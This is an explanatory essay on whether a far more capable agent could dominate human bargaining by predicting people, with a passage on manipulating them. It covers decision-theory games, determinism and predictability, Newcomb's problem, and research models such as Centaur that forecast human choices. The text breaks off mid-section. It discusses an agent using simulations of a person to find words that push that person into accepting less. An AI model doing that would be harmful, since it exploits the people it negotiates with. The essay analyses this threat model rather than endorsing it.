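# Human predictability and bargaining with far more capable agents

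## The argument from predictability and the games used to test it

People who bargain can guess at each other's limits but cannot observe them directly. A small literature in decision theory, and in the debate over machines far more intelligent than people, covers what would change if one side could foresee whatever the other would do. The side with foresight is called the predictor, and the other side is called the predicted party.

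Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 that illustrates the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses it to discuss how an ideal agent would choose. A person and an agent that can fully simulate the person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. If the total is higher, as with two 6s, neither receives anything. If one player writes 4 and the other writes 3, they receive $4 and $3, and the remaining $3 goes unclaimed.

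People disagree about who wins. Some think the agent takes nearly everything, because it knows what the person will write and the person knows nothing comparable about the agent. Others think the person writes 9 and the agent, having predicted this, writes 1 because a dollar is better than nothing. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the person barely understands how the agent decides and has only heard that it predicts very well. The agent follows updateless decision theory, a proposed rule of rational choice that Soares and Fallenstein otherwise favour, and it loses. They call this result uncomfortable because the agent's greater predictive power leaves it worse off.

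### The argument in six premises

The belief that the agent must win predates Slepnev's game. In September 2000, Darin Sunley told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, that nobody can win a negotiation against something that "quite rightly views you as a deterministic process". A deterministic process is one whose present state and inputs fix what it does next. Yudkowsky (2000), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied "Exactly" in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* The full argument runs as follows.

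1. A person's choices follow from the person's physical state and from the inputs the person receives.
2. A far more capable agent could therefore foresee the person's responses.
3. Whoever foresees the responses can offer the least that the other side will accept.
4. The person cannot profit from being foreseen.
5. The person cannot foresee the agent in return.
6. The agent can also change the person's responses.

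Therefore the agent takes almost everything there is to gain from the deal.

The agent has to predict the person's response rule, meaning how the person would respond to each possible offer, and not just a single act. A shopkeeper's response rule might be to sell a lamp at $40 or more and refuse anything lower. A sale at $45 would be one act that follows from this rule.

Sunley pictured an agent that tests its replies on a trillion detailed simulations of a person in the time the person takes to draw a breath. Yudkowsky thought that much computation unnecessary. He pointed out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was about evenly matched with the computer Deep Blue, which examined far more moves per second, because Kasparov worked with the regularities of the game. In Yudkowsky's view, human behaviour also has regularities, including a limited stock of emotional tones and intuitions, which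 an agent could track without modelling neurons. He wrote that this would take knowledge and intelligence considerably above the human level, but that a fairly mild step beyond the human, short of superintelligence, would be enough. If people cannot model even one another in this way, they can hardly expect to model the agent, which is what the fifth premise claims. The result is one-sided transparency, in which only the agent can read the other party's decision process.

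People who took the idea seriously already disagreed about how large the gap in ability must be. In another mailing-list exchange, someone asked whether you could oppose a "Power", an intelligence far beyond even an enhanced human, while it ran a simulation of you. Billy Brown answered that one could oppose an enhanced human but not a Power, unless the odds favoured the weaker side so heavily that nothing the Power did could matter. Yudkowsky thought the gap between an ordinary human and an enhanced one was already large enough.

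Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is that the agent uses its foresight to offer the least that the person will accept. Premise 4 is that the person cannot use the agent's foresight to their own advantage, and anyone who writes down 9 in Slepnev's game is betting that this is false. The last premise is needed because the least that the person will accept may be a great deal. Foresight alone would then leave the agent with a poor bargain, and it would first have to influence the person to accept less. Sunley was confident that it could. He wrote that, given a trillion simulations of a nun at prayer, he could construct a sentence that would set her screeching like a chimpanzee, in a passage that Yudkowsky (2000) quoted later the same day.

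Other members of the list objected at once, to different steps of the argument. Thompson (2000) disputed the premise, holding that whether a human mind is a deterministic process was still an open question. Finney (2000) disputed the step from determinism to control, arguing that a gun going off in his direction is a deterministic process and would still defeat him. Sunley (2000) replied that anyone facing a gun that is already firing has failed to predict the person who fired it.

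### The vocabulary of bargaining

Testing the premises requires a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, a woman owns a bicycle that is worth $100 to her, and a buyer values it at $160. A party's outside option is what it gets if no agreement is reached. Hers is to keep the bicycle, worth $100. A sale would create a surplus of $60, the amount by which the value of an agreement exceeds the combined value of the two outside options, and the price determines how she and the buyer divide it.

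Her acceptance threshold is the worst offer she would still accept. She has no reason to set it below $100, but it may be higher. She might find $105 insulting, for example, and keep the bicycle unless she is offered at least $120. A buyer who can predict her answers would then offer $120, and she would get $20 of the surplus. The least a person will accept can therefore be more than the least that would leave them no worse off. Predicting the threshold gets the agent "almost everything" only if these two amounts are close or the agent can push the first down towards the second.

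A party's best response is the move that gives it the most, given the other side's move. If an oncoming car keeps left, the best response is to keep left too. An equilibrium is a combination of moves in which each party's move is a best response to the others' moves. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by switching alone, and so is everyone driving on the right.

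Commitment means permanently giving up, in advance, the ability to act otherwise, as when a general burns the bridge behind his army so that it cannot retreat. A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless the other side complies, and carrying it out usually hurts both sides. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a human predicts the behavior of a machine. A researcher who can foresee how an AI system will behave builds a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. The researcher can release it and then demand $100 million to switch it off, but will do so only when confident that the system will pay. Whether the researcher makes the threat therefore depends on the system's rule for responding to threats.

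Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors and chess, the source of Yudkowsky's comparison, are both zero-sum. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose next move the opponent can foresee loses every round. In a mixed-motive game, the players share some interests and conflict on others. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

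Bargaining is a mixed-motive game because the buyer and seller both want a sale but disagree about the price. Rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive, so we can't infer how much predicting the other player helps in bargaining from how much it helps in that game.

### Three games

In Slepnev's demand game, two players each name a share of $10 without seeing the other's number. If the total is at most $10, each receives what they named; otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to $10 is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing their demand alone. A player who asked for less would receive less, and one who asked for more would push the total over $10 and receive nothing. In whole dollars there are eleven such pairs, from 0 and 10 through 5 and 5 to 10 and 0.

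Only one other pair passes the test, the pair in which both players name 10. Each then gets nothing whatever number they switch to, so neither has a reason to change. If the total is below 10, either player could have gotten more by asking for more. If any other pair totals more than 10, both players get nothing, and a player facing a demand of less than 10 could have gotten the remainder by naming it.

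Rationality, in the sense of making a best response, therefore rules out leaving money unclaimed but does not determine how it is split. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, the interviewer suggested to the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that if game theory prescribes only that players play an equilibrium, and there are many, it predicts little. The interviewer added that the theory does not easily represent how players are drawn to options that stand out, the obvious one here being $5 each. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. A forum post, *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, notes that very capable machines may all want a Pareto-optimal outcome and still insist on different ones. In this game, all eleven pairs that add up to 10 are Pareto-optimal.

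Perfect prediction removes the agent's uncertainty about what the person will write, but it doesn't determine what the person writes. If the person is going to write *y*, and *y* is less than 10, the agent's best response is 10 − *y*. A person who writes 1 out of fear gets $1 and leaves the agent $9, while a person who writes 9 gets $9 and leaves the agent $1. In both cases, the agent has predicted perfectly and made its best response.

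In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder then accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both are paid accordingly, and if not, both get nothing. The responder's strategy is a response rule, since it has to cover every possible offer. If the rule is to refuse anything below $4, a proposer who knows this does best to offer $4, and the responder does best to accept. That is an equilibrium, and so is the corresponding pair for any other threshold. Game theorists usually discard most of these equilibria because a responder offered $1 would lose a dollar by refusing it. Once they assume that the responder will take any positive sum, the responder ends up with a dollar at most. A predictor doesn't need that assumption, because it can find out what this particular responder would refuse.

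In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. A driver who swerves alone is slightly humiliated, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves enjoys a small triumph, and a collision is a disaster for both. The table below gives one possible set of payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
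| A keeps going | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In each, one driver swerves and the other keeps going, and each driver wants to be the one who keeps going. A driver who is sure that the other will not swerve does best to swerve, losing 1 instead of 10. The demand game has the same structure, with a demand for 9 corresponding to keeping going and a total above 10 corresponding to the crash.

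### What counts as a decisive advantage

An agent can get most of the money in a negotiation for reasons unrelated to foresight. It might take the money by force, or it might have less need of a deal. Suppose the agent and a person are dividing $10, and if the talks fail, the agent collects $8 elsewhere and the person collects nothing. The surplus from a deal is then only $2. If the agent leaves with $9, it has taken half of that surplus, and its share is larger than the person's because of its outside option.

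Here, a decisive advantage means taking nearly all the surplus because of prediction. The effect of prediction is the difference between what an agent gets and what the same agent would get in the same position without foresight. For example, a proposer dividing $10 in the ultimatum game who cannot predict the responder might offer $5 to be safe. If the proposer could foresee that this responder would accept $1, it would offer $1 and keep $9, gaining $4 from prediction.

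Many cases mix prediction and force. If the researcher with the virus releases it and the AI system pays, the researcher ends up $100 million ahead. If the system refused, the researcher would end up $150 million behind, so the researcher gains $250 million from the payment. The system gains $50 million, because it loses $100 million instead of $150 million. The researcher takes five sixths of the surplus, but that surplus exists only because of the virus, which is a means of force. The researcher foresaw that using it was safe. Persuasion can also be a mixture. If an agent uses its model of a person to find words that will lower the person's threshold, its gain counts as a product of prediction, because it would not have known which words to choose without the model. But if it lowers the threshold by emptying the person's bank account, the gain comes from force, however well it foresaw the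 reply.

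## Why determinism does not settle whether a person can be predicted

The first premise, that a person's responses have physical causes, does not imply the second, that a far more capable agent could foresee them. For example, a shuffled deck is in a definite order, but none of the players knows which card is on top.

### Kinds of predictability

A universe is deterministic if its complete state at one moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one state at each later moment. This definition does not require anyone to know the state or the laws. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object in nature, and could analyse all of it. Nothing would be uncertain to this intellect. An event is predictable in principle if such an intellect could foresee it.

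Actual predictors have limited measurements, computing power and time. An event is predictable to a given agent if that agent can work out the outcome from its data in the time it has. For example, a cheat who marked the cards can predict the top card of the deck, while honest players can't.

A question is computable if some step-by-step method answers every instance of it in a finite number of steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop, even though each program runs deterministically. This result matters little for bargaining because it depends on programs that may run forever. If a person has one minute to answer an offer, a simulation of the person only has to cover that minute.

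Something is statistically predictable if predictions about it succeed over many cases. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down this year, but it knows roughly how many will.

Determinism does not guarantee that an actual agent can predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly doubled, dropping any whole-number part each time. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The rule fixes every step, but an error in the starting number doubles each time, so an observer who is off by a thousandth cannot predict the result after ten steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) notes that a finite predictor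 cannot make perfectly accurate measurements or store a number with infinitely many digits.

Some computations also have no known shortcut. Suppose a computer scrambles a password with a cryptographic function, scrambles the result, and does this a billion times. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn the final string is to do all the scrambling, so a predictor can get it in advance only with a faster computer. For this reason the computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, puts little weight on computing limits as a protection against being predicted. They may stop a person from predicting himself, but another predictor needs only somewhat more computing power than he has. Aaronson sees getting the necessary information about the person as the more serious obstacle.

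Determinism is not necessary for prediction either. Suppose a woman accepts 95% of the even splits she is offered in the ultimatum game, and chance alone decides when she refuses. An agent that always forecasts acceptance will still be right 19 times out of 20. It can also use these odds to choose its offers. When it divides $10, offering her $5 earns it $4.75 on average. If she accepts $3 only 60% of the time, offering $3 earns it an average of $4.20, so it does better to offer $5.

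### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The obstacles described so far are limits on data and computing power, and a more capable agent would have fewer of them. Some philosophers argue that certain predictions would fail even without such limits. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. A forecaster must tell the box which light it will flash, and the box is wired to flash the other one. Such a box is deterministic and easy to build.

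Rummens and Cuypers call the forecast *P* and the action *A*. The forecaster succeeds if *P* = *A*, but the wiring ensures that *A* = not-*P*. The forecaster would therefore need a forecast for which *P* = not-*P*, and there is none. A better wiring diagram or a faster computer would not help, because there are only two possible forecasts and both are wrong.

The outcome is still fixed. Suppose the forecaster's designer has set it to say "red" whenever it finds no solution. It will then say "red", and the box will flash green. A bystander could write "green" on a slip of paper and be right. Even the forecaster could work this out, but if it announced "green", the box would flash red.

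The box is a simplified version of an older argument. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. As Rummens and Cuypers recount, he held that a predictor could not describe its own act of describing or contain enough information about itself. He also used Gödel's theorem, which says that a consistent mathematical system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a machine could not tell in advance whether it could answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that returns an error message whenever it gets a mathematical question, and the machine could easily foresee that message. In any case, Popper's arguments concern self-prediction, so they do not rule out an agent predicting somebody else.

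Donald MacKay argued from 1960 onwards that learning of a forecast changes a person's brain, and that the forecast may not hold for the changed brain. He counted a forecast as true only if it would still hold after the person learned of it and believed it, so he concluded that a person's future choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible. If someone secretly writes down that you will order soup, and you do, it seems odd to say the forecast wasn't true just because you might have ordered salad had you read it.

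In 1965 Michael Scriven dropped the requirement that anyone reveal the forecast. He supposed that the person has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, and so can work out the forecast alone and do the opposite. Scriven took this to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966. On Rummens and Cuypers' reading, they treated the problem as a race in which each side tries to finish calculating the other in time, so the result depends on which is faster. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this race by requiring the forecaster to commit to a forecast at a set time and then giving the box enough time to react.

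Scriven's version is of little use to a person facing a far more capable agent, because the person lacks the agent's information and computing power. If premise 5 is right and the person cannot predict the agent, they cannot work out a hidden forecast and have to learn of it some other way.

Philosophers still disagree about what the box shows. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an external predictor, which stands outside the universe, from an embedded one, which is part of it. The laws and the initial state already fix both what an embedded predictor prints and what the box does. Requiring the two to match adds a condition but leaves nothing free to adjust, so the condition may be impossible to meet. An external predictor's forecast has no effect on the universe, so it can always match what the box does, and determinism guarantees predictability only in this case.

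Ismael adds that no embedded predictor could have Laplace's complete information. However many facts it has collected, the pull of one more object somewhere could change the outcome, so it would also need to know that there is nothing else. Relativity strengthens this limit because nothing travels faster than light, so an event one second from now may depend on influences too far away for any signal from them to have arrived. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability (2024)* rejects the larger conclusions and holds that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems.

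This dispute is about perfect prediction of everything, and a negotiator needs much less. Astronomers predict Jupiter's position without knowing the state of the whole universe, and, as Rummens and Cuypers point out, they can safely ignore the gravitational effect of their own calculations. People are harder to isolate from a forecast than planets. Ismael notes that published election forecasts change who turns out to vote, and that investors trade on one another's predictions.

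People can also choose to behave like the box. Ismael's earlier chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability*, argues that you can adopt a policy of acting against any announced prediction, even if determinism is true. But most people usually don't. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you will probably help. A person with the opposite policy, always acting as predicted, would make every announced prediction true.

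Between these extremes, a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of announcing its forecast. Suppose a man decides how much to give to charity by starting at $20 and adding half of whatever someone forecasts he will give. If the forecast is $10, he gives $25. If it is $60, he gives $50. But if it is $40, he gives $40, so the forecast is correct even though it influenced him.

The forum post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* considers a similar case, in which a superintelligence shows you a formal proof of what you are going to do. The post claims that you can make the proof wrong by deciding to act otherwise. One commenter replied that the superintelligence would search for a proof that remains true after you have seen it. Another treated the person as a function of many inputs, including the proof. The proof alone might not produce the predicted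 act, but it might in combination with other inputs. Neither reply helps with the box with two lights, because its only possible inputs are the two forecasts, and both fail. But they may well work on a person who would not defy every prediction.

### Hidden forecasts and response rules

The impossibility result applies only when the predicted party learns the forecast in time to react to it. Aaronson points out that Alice can seal her prediction of Bob in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. She could also send him an encrypted prediction and hold back the key until then. Either way, Bob would see that she had predicted him correctly, but too late to defy her.

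A forecaster can also predict the box's whole response rule. "Red if told green, green if told red" correctly describes everything the box will do. Anyone who knows this rule and can choose what to tell the box can make it flash either light. The box is therefore completely controllable, even though it makes any forecast announced to it wrong.

In bargaining, a forecast is harder to keep secret because an offer can reveal it. If an agent that predicts very well offers you $3 out of $10, you may suspect that it expects you to accept. You could resolve to refuse any offer that seems to be based on such a forecast. If you suspect every offer, you will refuse them all, which is easy to predict. If you make an exception for offers of at least $5, you have an acceptance threshold of $5. Either way, a forecast of how you respond to offers from a known predictor already accounts for your refusals.

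The agent has to forecast how you respond when you know that it can predict you. It might get this wrong if it studied only how you respond to offers from ordinary people. It also has to keep its forecast of your rule to itself, because if it tells you that you will accept $4 and refuse $3, you can decide to refuse $4. Whether such refusals would leave you better off is a separate question from whether the agent could foresee them.

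### Initial conditions that nobody can measure

An agent that cannot measure what it needs to predict a person would fail even if it kept its forecasts secret. Aaronson speculates that some of the relevant information might be physically impossible to ever obtain. He distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where no one can assign a definite probability. The decay of a radioactive atom is unpredictable in the first sense, but physicists know the probabilities, so they can predict the behavior of large numbers of atoms very well. He asks whether human choices could be unpredictable in the second, stronger sense.

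Aaronson's proposal relies on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out any procedure for making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Measuring such a state generally disturbs it. Aaronson suggests that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", have come down from the early universe without anything making a lasting record of them. A particle of light carrying a freebit might strike a brain and affect whether a tiny channel in a nerve cell opens. If the brain then amplified that difference into a different decision, a predictor would have needed to know the freebit in advance. It would have had no record to learn the freebit from, and a scan detailed enough to capture the relevant states would disturb them.

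Each step could fail. The brain may not depend on single quantum events, or the amplification may take far longer than a decision does. Aaronson also considers the objection that weather is chaotic, so a storm would have the same claim to freedom as a person. He answers with the example of a forecast that gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a particular day next year. One extra butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, because the forecast already averages over countless disturbances of that size. A brain might be different, because a small disturbance to a nerve cell on the verge of firing could shift the probability of a whole decision. This possibility is a reason to investigate brains, but the argument does not establish that they work this way.

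Another objection to the idea that unpredictability from freebits has much to do with freedom uses the example of a deterministic AI system that gets its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If freebits make the gerbil unpredictable, the combined system is unpredictable too, although the gerbil contributes nothing to its intelligence. In bargaining, an observer who cannot predict the gerbil may still know that the system never sells for less than $40. Unpredictability protects a negotiator only to the extent that it affects which offers the negotiator accepts.

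Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* questions the link between freedom and unpredictability. In its "Toddler Test", you ask a toddler anything and the toddler says "no". The answers are completely predictable, but toddlers play this game to exercise their free will. The article adds that nobody knows when the toddler will stop. A negotiator cares more about what the answers will be than whether they are free. During a "no" phase, the negotiator can predict that the toddler will refuse the next few offers, even without knowing when the phase will end.

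### Newcomb's problem and prediction by simulation

Philosophers have debated how to act in front of a good predictor since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

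Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you should expect to get, given that you perform it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Let *R* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice you make. Under the evidential theory, taking one box is worth *R* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. With *R* = 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000, so the evidential theory recommends taking one box. The causal theory recommends taking both, because the boxes are already filled and taking the second adds $1,000 whatever the first contains.

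The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stresses that this conflict requires little accuracy. The evidential theory favours one box whenever *R* is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Neal argues that a predictor could be usefully accurate without advanced technology by sorting people into categories. Philosophy graduate students, for instance, probably differ from other people in how often they take both boxes. In a story that Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and her answer may be enough for a good guess. Neal adds that a contestant who knows the question, and knows what such students usually do, can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.

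Neal also mentions a version in which both boxes are transparent. Suppose a participant takes both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is missing. The predictor cannot be right about this participant, because the contents reveal its prediction and the participant then does the opposite. If the participant instead takes one box when the million is there and both when it is missing, the predictor is right whatever it puts in the box. Whether a correct prediction is possible therefore depends on the participant's rule, as with the box with two lights.

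Neal argues that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology and may be impossible. On a functionalist view of consciousness, a mind is defined by how it works rather than what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious. It would have no way to tell that it was a simulation, so you could be the simulation while you deliberate over the boxes.

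If you are the predictor's simulated copy, your choice affects what the predictor puts in the opaque box. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the copy or the original, and you care how much money the original gets. Taking one box gains the original $1 million if you are the copy and costs the original $1,000 if you are not, so it is better by $499,500 on average. Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates thoughts, and both boxes when it relies on statistics. Aaronson gave a similar reading in 2013, in which you and the predictor's simulation of you are two beings with a common interest.

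The argument depends on the copy being conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism can say that a conscious participant must be the original, which removes the reason for taking one box. Neal acknowledges that others may think such a simulation breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. He also considers a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations, and finds that choosing at random may then be the participant's best option.

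A negotiating agent might use simulation in the same way, offering a detailed copy of you $1, $2 and so on, and then offering you the lowest amount the copy accepted. If you might be the copy, you have a reason to refuse a low offer, because your refusal would raise the offer the original receives. You would have no such reason if the agent relied on statistics about people like you, because there would be no copy. Exact prediction by simulation can therefore change how a person ought to respond, and the simulation would then have to reproduce that change.

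### What a bargainer needs to predict

An agent dividing $10 with you in whole dollars can make eleven different offers, from $0 to $10. If you accept every offer at or above some minimum and refuse the rest, there are only twelve rules you could be following, one for each possible minimum and one for refusing everything. Four well-chosen yes-or-no facts about you would identify which one. The agent does not need to know what you will think about while you decide, how long you will hesitate or what words you will use.

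So the second premise does not follow from determinism, but the agent doesn't need most of what that premise claims. Chaos in the brain may make your thoughts a minute from now unpredictable without changing which offers you would take. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature in London at noon on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Freebits would matter only if they often changed whether you accepted or refused. Self-defeating predictions matter only if you learn of the forecast and are willing to act against it, and an agent can include that willingness in its forecast.

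The accuracy an agent needs depends on how low an offer it wants to make. Suppose it is splitting $10 with you, is certain that you would accept $4, and thinks you might accept $3. Offering $4 leaves it with $6. Offering $3 leaves it with $7 if you accept and nothing if you refuse, so the lower offer is better on average only if the chance that you accept is above six in seven, or about 86%. An agent can get a deal by knowing roughly what people accept, but it has to know a lot about you in particular to safely offer the least you would take.

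Longer negotiations are harder to predict. Five whole-dollar offers between $0 and $10 can be made in 161,051 different sequences, and your answer to the fifth offer may depend on the previous four. High stakes can also make prediction harder. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts what most people will order for dinner and which socks they will wear, but regularly fails to predict their most important, life-changing decisions. Such a machine would do well at haggling over a lamp, but it might do badly when a family is deciding whether to sell its home, because the family may never have faced a similar choice and the machine would have few earlier answers to learn from.

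## How well human choices can be predicted so far

### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

Economists have run the ultimatum game since 1982, so an agent that knew nothing about a particular person could start from how people generally play it. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of the offers. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game* later pooled 97 observations from 42 articles and found an average offer of 42.3%.

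Proposers offer only a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, the sums ranged from a tiny fraction of a country's annual output per head to 17.6% of it, or about two months' worth, and the share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points across that range. Responders also refused less often when the sum was larger.

A forecaster who predicted that every offer would be accepted would have been right about 84% of the time. That accuracy is of limited use because most of the offers were generous. The agent in the argument wants to know who would accept $1 or $2 out of $10, and a responder who accepts $4 reveals little about that.

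Some experiments measure the acceptance threshold by asking responders, before they see any offer, to name the lowest one they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders are less willing to accept under this method than when they respond to an actual offer. An agent that relied on the thresholds people stated might therefore offer more than it had to.

Refusal rates also differ between studies much more than offers do. Responders' behaviour differs between parts of the world, while proposers' does not, and standard measures of national culture explain almost none of the difference. Oosterbeek and colleagues could not analyse how widely offers varied within a study, because the papers seldom reported it. They call averages a crude summary of the game. The lowest offer a person will accept also changes with the average offer they expect, and how much they expect offers to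 vary affects how strictly they keep to that limit.

### Choices in simple games

The largest study of strategic choice so far covers games in which two players each pick one of two options at the same time. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416 such games and collected 93,460 choices from people recruited online. Each participant played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and wasn't told the results between games. In one of the games, the participant picked a row and the opponent picked a column. The participant's points come first in each cell.

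| | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Participant picks A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Participant picks B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A participant who thinks the opponent picks at random expects 23.5 points from row A and 24.5 from row B, so the two look almost equally good. A participant who thinks one step further will notice that the opponent never earns less by picking C than by picking D. If the opponent picks C, B earns the participant 34 points and A only 17.

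Behavioural theories combine this kind of limited reasoning with noise, meaning that people tend to choose the better option but don't always do so. Zhu and colleagues use the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A, EU is the value the participant expects from each option, and a higher η means less noise. If η is 0.1 and points measure value, the first participant above picks B 52% of the time and the second, if sure that the opponent will pick C, does so 85% of the time.

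Zhu and colleagues compared such theories with a neural network trained to predict, from the payoffs alone, the share of people who chose each row. They scored each theory by how much it improved on random guessing, as a percentage of the network's improvement. The standard equilibrium theory scored 22%. A theory with one step of reasoning, noise and an aversion to risk scored 82%. When they let a network adjust the depth of reasoning and the noise to each game, the score rose to 97%.

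A score of 100% here means matching the network, which was imperfect. In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the network accounted for 92% of the variation between games in the share of people choosing a row. Its forecasts typically missed that share by 8 or 9 percentage points, compared with about 30 for random guessing. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and about 1,000 new participants, the theory with adjustable noise accounted for 91% of the variation.

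These are forecasts of groups. If 70% of people choose A in a game, an agent that knows this share but nothing else about the players can do no better than guess A for everyone, and it will be wrong about 30% of them. To find one person's acceptance threshold, the agent has to know how that person differs from the rest.

The study also suggests that people's choices may be harder to predict in complicated negotiations, because people chose less consistently in games with a more complex payoff structure. They also took somewhat longer over those games and felt less sure of their answers, but both correlations were weak (between 0.2 and 0.25).

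### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that predicts individual choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. In some of these experiments, people chose between slot machines or lotteries. The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the remaining 10%.

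Each model's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the participant's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave the actual choice about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. For each prediction, Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices in the session, much as a negotiator can learn from the other side's previous replies.

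Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data. It outperformed both Llama and a specialised model on a familiar task with a new cover story and on a task with three slot machines. Its training data had included tasks with two machines or more than three, but none with exactly three. It also predicted people's responses better than Llama did in tests of logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

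In the test closest to bargaining, participants guessed how others would act in four well-known economic games. When Centaur took a participant's place, it correctly guessed 64% of human choices but only 35% of those made by an artificial agent with matching statistics. Human participants had also guessed human choices more accurately than the agent's. However, Psych-101 contains few economic games and little information about its participants' ages, personalities or circumstances.

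Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system works as people do. These objections barely weaken the second premise, because an agent can predict whether you will accept $4 without knowing why.

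Other critics question what Centaur's accuracy depends on. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Ding and Liu tested the model with the instructions removed, with all the context removed, or with misleading instructions. A person could not do the tasks properly under these conditions, so if Centaur still forecasts well, it must be relying on statistical patterns in the answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar suspicion. An outside commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought Ding and Liu had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders. But he added that they had tested only four tasks, that Centaur still did best with its context intact, and that the broader programme was "not refuted".

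This second criticism matters for bargaining because a forecaster that relies on patterns in earlier answers has little information about a decision someone is making for the first time, such as selling a home. Science (2025) reported another complaint, that Centaur recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can. A forecaster with that fault would overestimate what the other side can remember or work out during a negotiation.

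### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict individual people's responses from what they said about themselves. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later.

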